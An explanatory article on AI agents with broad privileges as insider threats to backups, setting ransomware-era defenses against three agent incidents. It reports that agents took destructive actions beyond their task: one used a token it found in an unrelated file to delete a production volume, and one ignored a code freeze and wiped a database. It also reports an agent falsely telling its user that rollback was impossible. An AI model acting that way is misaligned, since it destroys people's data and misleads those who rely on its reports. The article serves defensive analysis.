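# AI agents with broad privileges as insiders: which ransomware-era backup defenses still work

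## What is an insider, and what are backups defended against?

A backup is a copy of data that its owner keeps in case the original is lost. For most of the past decade, companies designed their backups to withstand ransomware crews, criminals who encrypt or destroy a victim's data and demand payment. Such a crew starts outside the company's systems and may need days to get from one stolen password to the server that holds the backups. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a command line. If a company uses one to administer its systems, the agent is already logged in and may need only a single request to delete the backups.

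### One company's database and its copies

An imaginary small company books appointments for dental clinics. All its essential data is in one database, which it rents from a cloud provider. At two every morning, a scheduled job takes a snapshot, a frozen copy of the whole database at that moment. The company also runs a replica, a second live database in another building that repeats every change to the first within a second or so. The provider keeps each snapshot for a retention period of 30 days, then deletes it to save space.

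The replica and the snapshots protect against different losses. If the main database's disk fails at ten in the morning, the company switches to the replica and loses almost nothing. If an employee deletes the appointments table at ten by mistake, the replica doesn't help because it has repeated the deletion. The snapshot from two o'clock still contains the table, so the company loses only eight hours of new bookings. Slow damage is worse because every clean snapshot may expire before anyone notices. If a faulty program garbles phone numbers for six weeks before it is noticed, even the oldest surviving snapshot contains twelve days of garbled numbers.

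Protection against losses like these depends on how far apart the copies are in space and time. When the threat is deletion by someone authorized to delete data, it also depends on who has permission to delete each copy.

Cloud customers create, configure and delete resources by sending requests to an interface called the control plane, and never touch the disks themselves. Each request carries a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves identity or grants access. Each credential has a set of permissions. One might allow its holder only to read the database, while another also allows taking or deleting snapshots. If the permissions cover the request, the provider carries it out, whatever the reason for it. The *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition* (2018), from the CERT National Insider Threat Center at Carnegie Mellon University, uses "control plane"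 more broadly, to include the hardware and management software that run the cloud. It warns that access to the control plane generally gives "almost total control of any applications running in that cloud".

Now suppose the booking company has one administrator account that can delete the database, the replica and all 30 snapshots. Misuse of that account could destroy every copy of the data and leave the company with nothing to restore from.

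Adding more snapshots doesn't protect against the misuse of an account that can delete them all. Suppose each disk has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. If disks fail independently, the chance that two both fail that year is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that three all fail is 1 in a million. But if there is a 1 in 100 chance that somebody uses the administrator account to delete everything, by malice or by mistake, the chance of losing every snapshot that way is also 1 in 100, whether there are 30 or 300. At least one copy has to be stored where that account cannot delete it.

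Defending backups against insiders was standard advice well before AI agents, based on experience with people. The CERT National Insider Threat Center recommended that no one person have access to both the online data and the physical backup media, and that a second person approve any change to the backup process. Its collection of more than 1,500 cases includes insiders who deleted backups, stole backup media (in one case from an off-site store) or sabotaged the backup mechanism.

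Two of the cases show the range of outcomes. In one, an administrative assistant saw a newspaper advertisement for what looked like her own job, went into the office late on a Sunday night and deleted the company's data. The owner found on Monday that no backups were available. In the other, a programmer at a financial institution planted a logic bomb, which is code that stays inactive until a certain condition is met. After he was dismissed, it deleted or altered 50,000 financial records. He had held administrator-level access to the database server, but the backup tapes survived. The institution used them to restore its records and to show that he had written the code, even though he had deleted some of the evidence.

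### Who counts as an insider

Official definitions of an insider threat cover much more than the disgruntled employee the term usually brings to mind. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as any person who has or once had authorized access to an organization's resources, or knowledge of them. The threat is that this person will use the access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. The listed harms include espionage, sabotage, and the "intentional or unintentional loss or degradation of departmental resources or capabilities".

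CISA divides unintentional insider threats into negligence and accident. A negligent insider generally knows the rules and ignores them, while an accidental one makes a mistake, such as mistyping an email address. At the booking company, the employee who deleted the wrong table is an accidental insider threat. A colleague who knows better but posts the administrator password in a group chat to save time is a negligent one. CISA says organizations can reduce accidents and limit their effects but can't prevent them entirely, which is largely why people keep backups.

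The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the security standards for US federal systems, gives three definitions of *insider threat* in its glossary. Two concern harm to the security of the United States. The third, from SP 800-53 Revision 5, the institute's catalogue of security controls, suits a private company because it extends the harm to an organization's operations and assets, to individuals and to other organizations. It also covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly" and counts the loss or degradation of resources as damage.

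Carnegie Mellon's definition is the plainest of the three. For the CERT National Insider Threat Center, the threat is that "an individual who has or had authorized access" to an organization's assets will use it, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that could harm the organization. The center revised its wording after the guide's previous edition, partly to include unintentional harm. The words "or had" extend the definition to people whose authorization has ended. In one case, a retail company dismissed a network engineer who, before leaving, had created a remote-access token in the name of a fictitious employee. A month later he talked the IT department into activating it. Several months after that, he used it to delete virtual machines and mailboxes and shut down a storage network. Restoring operations took 24 hours and cost the company more than $200,000.

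Each of these definitions from American agencies is based on authorized access and includes unintentional harm. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) reviewed the literature before revising its own terms and also found that most definitions of "insider" relate to access and leave out malice.

McDaniel (2026), in *AI Insider Threat*, reviews the same three definitions and concludes that an AI agent with trusted access qualifies as an insider. He writes for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed credentials, so the conclusion suits his employer. Read literally, the definitions describe people. CISA's uses "any person", Carnegie Mellon's uses "an individual", and the one in SP 800-53 refers to "her/his" access. CISA did not widen the term when it updated its insider threat guide in 2026, the first update in six years. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide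 Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive employees but not the risk from agents themselves.

The same agency was less strict in May 2026, when it joined the Australian Signals Directorate and four other security agencies in publishing guidance on AI agents. The guidance warns that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent "as an insider threat", using the agent's legitimate access while it appears to work normally. If we ignore the pronouns, the definitions have authorized access and the potential for harm in common. In that sense, an insider can be anyone or anything with such access, whatever its intent. It is harder to say how much else about human insiders applies to agents.

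### What an agent holds and what it can reach

An agent consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it. The model receives a task and some information about the state of the system, then produces text that names a tool and what to do with it, such as a command to restart a server. The surrounding software runs the command and returns the result to the model, which produces the next step. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. An agent without privileges to act could only make suggestions, and the agencies' guidance lists "action and execution privileges" among an agent's basic attributes, alongside its goals and tools.

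An agent's privileges come from its credentials, which it can get in several ways. The tidiest is for the company to create an account for the agent, with its own key and permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this, with permissions limited to the minimum that the approved tasks require.

Often, though, the agent uses a person's session. If a developer logs in to the cloud provider from a laptop and starts an agent in the same terminal window, all of the agent's commands run under the developer's login. A sponsored post published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, calls this kind of inherited access one of the biggest risks with agents, and notes that some tools have an automatic mode that skips the usual requests for permission. It also describes an attribution gap when agents have no distinct identities. The provider's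 log would show the developer's name whether the developer or the agent sent the command.

An agent may also find credentials that nobody gave it. Programs need keys to connect to one another, and people leave those keys in settings files, old logs and the saved state of command-line tools, where an agent that can read files can read them too. According to McDaniel, a carefully scoped identity covers only part of an agent's reach, because these keys let it act under a different identity.

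The booking company might ask an agent to find out why its test database is slow. The access granted is an account that can read and change only the test database. But the agent runs on a developer's machine, where the developer has a live session with permission to change the production database, the real one. A settings file on the same machine contains a token left over from last year's migration, which can delete anything in the company's cloud account, including snapshots. The access reachable includes the account, the session and the token. An audit of the agent's account would correctly find that the account cannot touch production, but the agent can do so through the developer's session.

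Working out what an agent can reach takes more than one pass, since one credential may give access to another. The company would have to list every credential the agent can use or read from where it runs, then everything those credentials open, including any further credentials stored there, and repeat until it finds nothing new. A token that can read the company's password store would make this list much longer.

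Granting an agent too much access is a different fault from letting it reach access it was never granted, and the two need different fixes. The agencies' guidance gives a hypothetical example of the first. An organization gives an agent write access across the file system so that it can install security patches. A user outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. Tighter permissions on the agent's account would have saved the logs. At the booking company, the agent's account is already as tight as it could be, so somebody has to revoke the old token or move the agent to a machine where it cannot read the file.

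The official definitions are based on authorized access, so they don't clearly cover the leftover token, which is valid but which nobody authorized the agent to use. An employee who logs in with a colleague's password found on a sticky note is in much the same position: the job makes them an insider, but it didn't include that access. The difference may matter a great deal to lawyers and auditors, but it doesn't protect the snapshots, because the control plane receives a valid credential with permission to delete them. For backups, then, what matters is the access an agent can reach. An agent is broadly privileged if the credentials it can use permit changes well beyond its current task, including the deletion of storage. The booking company's agent meets that definition, even though its task is only to work on a slow test database.

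## What did ransomware-era defenses assume about the attacker?

A ransomware crew has to complete several steps before it can demand money, and each step gives the victim a chance to stop it. Companies built most of their defenses around a particular step, so such a defense helps only if the attacker still has to take that step. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence in attacks from 2025 that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated. Mandiant's clients are only a sample of victims, but the account covers every step from entry to encryption.

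### An attack on the booking company

A crew attacking the company that books dental appointments first has to get in. In a third of Mandiant's cases, the confirmed or probable way in was a software flaw, most often in a firewall or a virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff connect from elsewhere. In 21% of the cases with a known way in, the crew used a stolen login. One crew guessed at VPN passwords on and off for nearly a year before succeeding. To block entry, the company installs security updates promptly and asks staff for a second proof of identity when they log in. Neither measure does much to stop someone who already has a working session.

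The crew is now on a receptionist's laptop and doesn't know what the company owns or where it's kept, so the next step is reconnaissance. Intruders ran ordinary network scanning tools in about half of the cases, and some appeared to look for backup scripts and password managers. One crew searched a victim's files for "cyber insurance", perhaps to work out how much ransom to demand. The defense is monitoring software that raises an alarm when the laptop starts scanning the network, which works because receptionists don't normally do that.

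The receptionist's account cannot delete snapshots, so the crew needs to gain more permissions than it started with, which is called privilege escalation. Sadayappan and colleagues call this "a critical step" because a highly privileged account lets the crew turn off security software, delete backups and spread ransomware across the network. Crews collected passwords from computers' memory, browsers and password managers. In about 10% of cases they went after credentials stored in one widely used backup product. Companies respond by giving each account only the permissions its job requires and by using separate accounts for administration. These measures slow an attacker who starts with a receptionist's permissions, but not one who starts with an administrator's.

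Once the crew has an administrator's account, it looks for the backups and deletes or disables them, often before it encrypts anything. Some ransomware does this automatically. In one case, a crew made the data inaccessible by taking control of the hardware underneath a backup system. The usual defense is to keep a copy offline, or behind a login that the main system's administrators don't have. This defense assumes much less about the attacker than the earlier ones do, because it still works when the crew controls the whole main system, as long as the crew hasn't obtained the second login.

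Then the crew encrypts the data. In about 43% of cases, the crew targeted the software that runs many virtual servers on one physical machine, where a single attack can disable all of them. Security software is meant to detect and stop the ransomware program or the sudden rewriting of thousands of files. This works only if the damage looks different from the company's normal activity.

The crew's last step is to demand payment. A company that can restore its data doesn't need to buy a decryption key, so good backups reduce what the crew can charge. Backups don't help with stolen data, which the crew can still threaten to publish. Investigators confirmed or suspected data theft in 77% of the 2025 cases, up from 57% the year before.

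All of this takes time, and many defenses depend on somebody using that time. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the median ransomware intrusion lasted nine days before the victim found out about it, or five days when the victim found out from the attacker. A typical victim therefore still had days to notice an intruder, although parts of the sequence have become very fast. Kutscher's (2026) summary of the same research, also titled *M-Trends 2026*, reports that the median time between one group's break-in and its handing the access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

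### Why crews went after the backups

Ransomware victims can restore their encrypted data from backups or pay the ransom. If the attackers destroy the backups first, paying may be the only option left. *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes* (Adam) analyzes a survey of 2,974 victims that the security company Sophos commissioned in early 2024. Of those organizations, 94% said the attackers had tried to compromise their backups, and 57% of the attempts succeeded, so a little over half of all the victims had their backups compromised.

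Of the organizations that lost their backups in these attempts, 67% paid to recover encrypted data, compared with 36% of those whose backups survived. Their median ransom demand was also higher ($2.3 million against $1 million), as was their median recovery cost ($3 million against $375,000). Lost backups probably don't explain all of these differences. The organizations that lost them were also more likely to have had their data encrypted (85% against 52%), and Adam suggests that poorly protected backups may go with weak defenses in general.

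A more recent figure is consistent with this, though it isn't directly comparable. According to Digitalisation World's *Immutable backup storage plus zero trust*, 96% of organizations hit by ransomware in the previous two years said attackers had targeted their backup data at least once. Object First, which sells backup storage, sponsored that research.

Mandiant's investigators give better evidence that attackers have changed their methods, because they have examined the damage themselves. They report that crews now systematically attack backups, login systems and the software that manages virtual servers, a practice they call recovery denial. Some crews delete backup files directly from cloud storage. According to Mandiant, organizations historically designed their defenses assuming that "recovery environments remained secure" even when attackers reached the main systems. Kutscher advises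 companies to separate backups from the corporate login system and to use immutable storage, which prevents anyone from altering or deleting a backup before a set date.

Many ransomware victims still recover data from backups. For Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), the research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed IT and security leaders at 2,158 organizations in 17 countries between January and March 2026. Each organization had between 100 and 5,000 employees and had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. The attackers encrypted data in 56% of the attacks. Among those victims, 66% used backups to get data back and 48% paid the ransom, so at least 14% did both. Backup use had fallen from 68% in the 2024 edition to 54% in 2025, and has now returned to roughly its 2024 level.

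Organizations that restore from backups may still not recover all their data. Compare the Cloud's *93% of IT Leaders Say Immutable Backups Are Critical for Ransomware* covers a survey of 700 IT decision-makers that the research firm Omdia conducted for Object First in February and March 2026. Only 39% of the organizations hit had recovered at least three quarters of their data, down from 57%. Object First sells backup storage and benefits from a bleak result, but the result doesn't contradict the Sophos figure. A victim that restored half its files from backup would count as a success in the Sophos survey but fall below the three-quarters threshold in Omdia's.

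### Five principles from the NCSC

*Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in November 2024, sets out five principles and pairs each with a particular threat that a cloud backup should withstand.

| Principle | Threat | Some suggested measures |
|---|---|---|
| Backups should withstand destructive actions | The attacker deletes, overwrites or alters the backups | Refuse changes to finished backups; offer soft delete; delay deletions; refuse destructive requests from customer accounts |
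| Nobody should be able to shut the customer out completely | The attacker disables or deletes every account that can reach the backups | Agree on a separate way in, such as a passphrase kept on paper |
| The customer can restore an older version if later ones are corrupt | The attacker floods the store with corrupted backups | Keep backups for a fixed time instead of keeping a fixed number; test restores regularly |
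| The customer protects the encryption keys | The attacker deletes or changes the key, which makes the backups unreadable | Keep a copy of the master key elsewhere, for example on paper in a safe |
| Significant changes trigger alerts | The attacker tampers with the backups unnoticed | Send alerts about mass deletions, stopped backups or new retention periods, even when the attempt fails |

The booking company's snapshots illustrate the third principle. If the company kept only its latest 30 snapshots, instead of keeping each one for 30 days, an attacker could corrupt the database and take 30 new snapshots in an afternoon, pushing out every clean one without sending a delete request. With a fixed 30-day period, each clean snapshot would remain until it was 30 days old.

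Soft delete hides data immediately but destroys it only after a waiting period, during which the customer can undo the deletion. NCSC adds that customers, and therefore attackers using their accounts, shouldn't be able to delete anything from the area that holds the hidden data. If an attacker soft-deletes every backup and nobody at the company notices before the waiting period ends, the data is gone.

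These principles don't depend on the attacker having limited privileges. One suggested measure is to refuse destructive requests from all customer accounts, including those of administrators, backup software and security scanners. A customer that needs to delete a backup early has to ask through a separate channel agreed in advance. An attacker who has taken over the customer's systems would then have to compromise a second, unconnected system.

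So the NCSC had already planned for an attacker who holds the administrator's password, but it assumed that this attacker wants to prevent recovery and hopes nobody will notice. Several of the measures also depend on something the attacker cannot reach, such as the passphrase on paper. An AI agent that can delete snapshots may have neither intention, but blocking the deletion works regardless of intent.

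### Had the outsider already disappeared?

One could object that attackers were already becoming less like outsiders before companies gave agents passwords, since so many ransomware crews log in. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, takes roughly this view of recent attacks in *Ransomware in 2025*, writing that attackers mostly targeted "the person who holds the key rather than the lock itself".

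In Sophos's 2026 survey, only 23% of attacks clearly started with a login that the attacker already had. Sophos reported that 79% began with what it calls an identity-based approach, and its headline attributed them to "compromised identities". That figure is the sum of four causes that victims reported: malicious email (26%), phishing (24%), compromised credentials (23%) and brute force, or password guessing (6%). A crew that sends phishing emails is still outside and trying to get a password.

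Mandiant's figures for entry with stolen credentials are no higher. Among ransomware cases with an identified way in, Sadayappan and colleagues attribute 21% to stolen credentials, including cases where this was only the suspected cause. Mandiant's annual report attributes 10%, but it separately counts the 30% of cases in which one group broke in and another took over, and some of those may also have begun with stolen credentials. On any of these counts, fewer than a quarter of attacks began with stolen credentials.

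The objection is stronger once the attackers are inside. In about 85% of Mandiant's cases, the intruders moved between computers through Windows' ordinary remote desktop feature, using accounts they had stolen or created. By the time they reached the backups, many looked like administrators.

Storm-0501 is Microsoft's name for a criminal group that has used ransomware since at least 2021. Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes the group's attack on a large company with several subsidiaries. The group already had administrator rights on part of the company's internal network, but it had to do considerably more work to control the cloud. It mapped the accounts and permissions, then tried to sign in as several privileged users. Every attempt failed because it had their passwords but couldn't meet the other login requirements. It then moved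 to another part of the network, mapped that too, and found a non-human account with the highest level of cloud privileges and no second login factor. After taking over that account, the group still had to try several of the company's machines before it found one from which the cloud would accept the login.

From then on, Storm-0501 could do almost anything an administrator could. It copied the data to its own servers, then began deleting snapshots, restore points, backup containers and whole storage accounts. Resource locks (settings that block deletion) and immutability policies stopped some deletions, so the group removed many of those protections and deleted more. Microsoft says resource locks are meant to prevent accidental deletion. A lock would probably have stopped an administrator's mistake, but Storm-0501 deleted locks that blocked it.

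Immutability policies stopped the group from deleting some of the data, so it tried to encrypt that data instead. It created a new encryption key, applied it to the storage and deleted the key. But Microsoft's cloud keeps deleted keys recoverable for 90 days by default, so the victim could get the key back and read the data. Microsoft also recommends a setting called purge protection, which prevents anyone from permanently deleting a key before that period ends. After destroying what it could, the group sent its ransom demand over Microsoft Teams from an employee's account.

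The second case has far fewer steps. Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025) reported attacks on two organizations that kept data in Amazon S3, the storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, named the attacker Codefinger. Codefinger found exposed access keys that let it read and write the victims' files. It used a standard AWS feature to encrypt the files again with its own key, which AWS uses but doesn't store. Then it set the files to be deleted within seven days and left notes with a Bitcoin address.

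Codefinger didn't exploit a software flaw, and Halcyon's report describes no privilege escalation, because the exposed keys already had the permissions it needed. AWS acknowledged in *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* (2025) that it is difficult to "reliably distinguish valid usage from malicious use" when the credentials are valid. It said its automatic measures had stopped a high percentage of attempts but still advised customers to protect themselves.

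Halcyon knew of no way to decrypt the files without paying. But the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025) noted that victims could restore their data if they had already turned on S3 versioning, which keeps earlier versions of a file when someone overwrites it. Versioning wouldn't help if the attacker's key could also delete the old versions. AWS also recommended copying critical data to another storage area, possibly in a different account. In April 2026, AWS began turning off the encryption feature by default for new storage areas, and for existing ones in accounts that had never stored anything with it, according to its *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026).

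The objection is therefore partly right. Storm-0501 was an outsider for most of its attack, and its failed logins gave the company several chances to notice it. Codefinger skipped most of the sequence. In both cases, a storage setting protected the data that survived, without anyone having to recognize the attacker first.

### A stolen credential and a granted one

S3 would have accepted the same requests from an AI agent holding one of the keys that Codefinger used. Using a stolen key differs from using a granted one only in what happens before and after the request.

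The first is entry. A thief often has to log in without the second factor or from the wrong kind of device, and checks for those two things delayed Storm-0501. The owner can also cancel a stolen key after learning of the theft. An agent uses its key from the machine where the company installed it, so nothing about the login would look wrong, and the company wants the key to work.

An attacker who steals a credential also has to find out what it opens. Storm-0501 spent much of its attack mapping accounts, storage and protections, the kind of activity that monitoring software looks for. An agent that administers the booking company's systems might also list every database and snapshot, but it would do so as part of its routine work. The company may even have written down for it where everything is.

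A criminal crew's hostile purpose affects how thorough it is. Storm-0501 wanted to leave its victim with nothing to restore, so when deletions failed, it went back and removed the locks blocking them. An agent told to free up disk space has no such aim, but it could still delete the only good copy by mistaking it for an old test.

Attackers' wish for payment gives victims some protection. A crew that wants money has a reason to keep the data recoverable, or at least to keep a copy. Codefinger had its encryption key to sell, and Storm-0501 had copied the data before deleting it. In the Sophos survey, only 2% of organizations with encrypted data got none of it back. Crews also have to announce themselves, which was how the victim learned of the attack in 44% of the ransomware cases in Mandiant's annual report. If an agent deletes the booking company's database and snapshots by mistake, there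 is no ransom note and nobody has a copy to sell. The company might first learn of the deletion when a dental clinic reports that it can't find its appointments.

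## How have AI agents destroyed data and backups without breaking in?

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, along with the backups attached to it. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was working for PocketOS and sent the deletion request with a valid token that the company had created, so no break-in was involved. Both PocketOS and its hosting company published accounts of the incident, which makes it the best documented of three public cases in which an agent wiped a live database.

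### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS rented its servers and storage from Railway, a cloud hosting company, and kept its database on a volume, or virtual disk. It also had a staging environment, a separate version of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes the agent's assignment as a routine task in staging. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

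During the task, the agent ran into a credential mismatch. Crane gives no details, but this usually means that a program is using a password or key that another service rejects. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token to do that, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses for its services. But the token worked across the company's whole Railway account and also allowed deleting volumes.

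The agent then sent Railway's API a single volumeDelete request with a volume's identifier. Railway's software checked the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database that customers were using. According to Crane, all this took nine seconds.

When Crane asked why, the agent said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This reply is weaker evidence than the confession Crane calls it, because a language model asked to explain an action will produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason played any part. The deletion request is firmer evidence, since Crane and Railway both published the same command.

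The agent's reply also quoted a rule from its instructions against destructive git commands (git tracks versions of code) unless the user asks for them. Read literally, that rule doesn't cover deleting a cloud volume. Crane says the project also had its own safety rules. All of these rules were only instructions to the model, and Railway's control plane didn't enforce them.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct more recent bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

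### What the common version gets wrong

Crane's post spread widely while he was still waiting for that answer, and many retellings leave out what happened afterward. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public incident tracker, reports that the agent deleted all the backups and caused significant data loss and a 30-hour outage. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives much the same account.

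On April 27, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had just told him the data had been recovered, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the customer is running again "with all their data".

So the agent can't have destroyed every copy. Railway keeps the backups a customer schedules and also what Abdelwahab calls "disaster backups", which it stores offsite for every customer in case hardware fails or a data center is lost. He explains that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them "look unavailable" in the customer's dashboard. Crane had good reason to think they were gone, since Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway restored from,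 so it's unclear whether the scheduled backups survived.

The 30-hour figure also needs correcting. Crane was counting how long Railway had gone since the deletion without giving him an answer about recovery. By then his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps in their records. As far as the two accounts show, PocketOS went without about three months of records for up to three days but lost none permanently.

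Railway already had a safeguard that would have made the incident much smaller. If a PocketOS employee had deleted the volume from the dashboard, the company would have had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used the programming interface, where deletions took effect immediately and had no undo option. Railway had limited the safeguard to the dashboard because, Abdelwahab explains, customers' deployment scripts rely on the interface simply carrying out authenticated requests. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, so a 48-hour window would have left him plenty of time.

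On May 1, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the programming interface now have the same 48-hour delay, so that an "overeager agent can't wipe out data in a single round-trip". Railway also delays the deletion of backups, and Abdelwahab promises to revisit how customers choose a token's scope. In mid-May, Railway added point-in-time recovery for Postgres, a common type of database, which lets customers restore a database to its state at a chosen moment.

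Abdelwahab also recommends routes that Railway designed for agents. Railway's own assistant holds destructive changes for a person to review, and a separate connection for outside agents uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. He writes that with this fixed set "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue", but that is true only if the agent uses no other route. The PocketOS agent could run commands and read files, so it called the programming interface directly and bypassed Railway's other protections. The new delay is more useful because it applies at the interface itself.

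### Did the agent have legitimate credentials?

Railway's software accepted the token as legitimate because PocketOS had created it, nobody had revoked it, and it carried permission to delete the volume. A key stolen by an outsider would have passed the same check, as Codefinger's stolen keys did at Amazon.

PocketOS hadn't given the agent that token, though. It had assigned the agent a task in staging and let it read files on a machine where the token was stored. The agent took the token, which was meant for managing domains, and used it to delete storage outside staging. Crane says the company would never have stored the token there if it had known what the token could do. In the ransomware sequence, this step would count as privilege escalation, but the agent needed only a file it could already read, not a software flaw or a password-stealing tool.

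The token was therefore legitimate only in that Railway accepted it. Like the booking company's leftover migration token, it was something the agent could reach but PocketOS had not granted.

Crane and Railway disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited and that "every token is effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones tied to a single project or to one environment within it, but concedes that the token-creation page didn't make the choice obvious. They are partly talking about different limits. Railway's narrower tokens limit where a token works, but Crane wanted to limit which actions it allows, so that a token for domains could change only domains. Abdelwahab describes such fine-grained permissions only for third-party apps that a user logs in to through Railway.

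A token confined to staging would have prevented this deletion. But PocketOS wanted to manage its services' domains, presumably including the live ones, which would have required a token with access to production. That token might still have been able to delete the production volume.

### Replit and the shared database

In the Replit case, the agent didn't have to look for a credential. Replit is a service where people describe an app in ordinary language and an agent writes and runs it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, had been building an app there for about nine days. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. According to SaaStr, the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters and deleted a production database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

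The agent could do this because development and production used the same database. Lemkin hadn't realized that, and SaaStr accepts some of the blame for it. The agent had instructions to change nothing during the freeze, but it still had the same access as before. Revoking its permission to write to the database would have enforced the freeze whether or not the model followed instructions.

It's unclear what the agent was trying to achieve. Fortune reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked after some database queries came back empty. That explanation may be unreliable, since the agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back because it had destroyed every version. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his post from the following day, saying the rollback had worked after all. The Stack found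 that Replit's introductory documentation already described rollback as covering database changes.

The agent destroyed the live data but not the means of recovering it. The remaining danger was that Lemkin would believe the agent's reply and give up. He later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the service would automatically separate development databases from production ones. He also promised a planning mode, in which users could discuss changes with the agent without letting it make any. SaaStr welcomed both but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze. Replit's *Data recovery* page now lists a separate recovery method for each kind of database. Customers on the Core plan can restore a production database to any point in the previous seven days.

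### DataTalks.Club and the command its owner approved

Fortune (2026) reported in March that an agent had destroyed the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, was setting up a different website at the time. He had already described the incident in detail in his newsletter, under the name alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

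He managed the platform with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform records what it has created in a state file, and the command "terraform destroy" deletes everything in that record. Terraform behaves as though nothing exists yet if the file is missing, and if someone substitutes the wrong file, the command deletes the resources listed there instead of the intended ones.

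On the evening of February 26, Grigorev was working on a new laptop with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform began building a second copy of resources that already existed. When he noticed the long list of resources, he stopped Terraform and asked the agent to find and delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied an archive with the old state file to the new laptop and pointed the agent to it. Grigorev didn't notice when the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the nearly empty state file with the one describing the live platform.

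The agent then proposed running "terraform destroy" instead of continuing to delete resources individually, saying this would be cleaner and simpler. The command would have removed the duplicates if run with the earlier state file, but with the new one it removed the live platform's database, network and servers. The database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

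Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because AWS took a snapshot every night at 2 a.m. When he looked for the latest one, he found a record of its creation but no snapshot. AWS support told him the same request had deleted the database and all its snapshots. Support staff found a copy that he couldn't see from his account, and they restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows. Upgrading his support plan to get a quick response added about 10% to his bill.

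Unlike Crane, Grigorev approved the command that deleted his data. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls telling the agent not to touch production and to show him a list before deleting anything. He was running it in a mode that skips permission requests. But when it suggested the destroy command, he thought it made sense and let the agent run it. The agent had permission to do so, and neither he nor the agent had correctly worked out what the command would delete.

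He blames the process that let the agent reach production, rather than the agent itself. His account gives some support for not blaming the agent, since Claude had advised him to keep the new website's setup separate from the course platform's, and he had refused in order to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. Each night, a scheduled job exports a backup to storage independent of the database and Terraform, so another destroy command wouldn't remove it. A second job creates a fresh database from the latest backup and checks that it can be read. He has kept everything in one AWS account because separate accounts would be extra work for one person. A credential with full control of that account could presumably still delete the exports, but he accepts that risk at his scale.

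### The missing steps of a ransomware attack

The agents skipped most of the steps a ransomware crew would have had to take to attack any of these companies: getting in, looking around, gaining permissions and finding the backups.

| Step | PocketOS | Replit | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | None: already running in the company's programming tool | None: part of the service | None: running on the owner's laptop |
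| Reconnaissance | Found a token in an unrelated file | None reported | Listed cloud resources at the owner's request |
| Privilege escalation | Yes, with the token | None: already connected to the live database | None: existing login covered production |
| Attack on backups | Same request as the database | None: rollback still worked | Same command as the database |
| Encryption and ransom | None | None | None |

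Defenses against break-ins had nothing to detect or block in any of the three cases, because the agents already had access. An alarm for unusual exploration would have had little to detect, since programming agents routinely read files.

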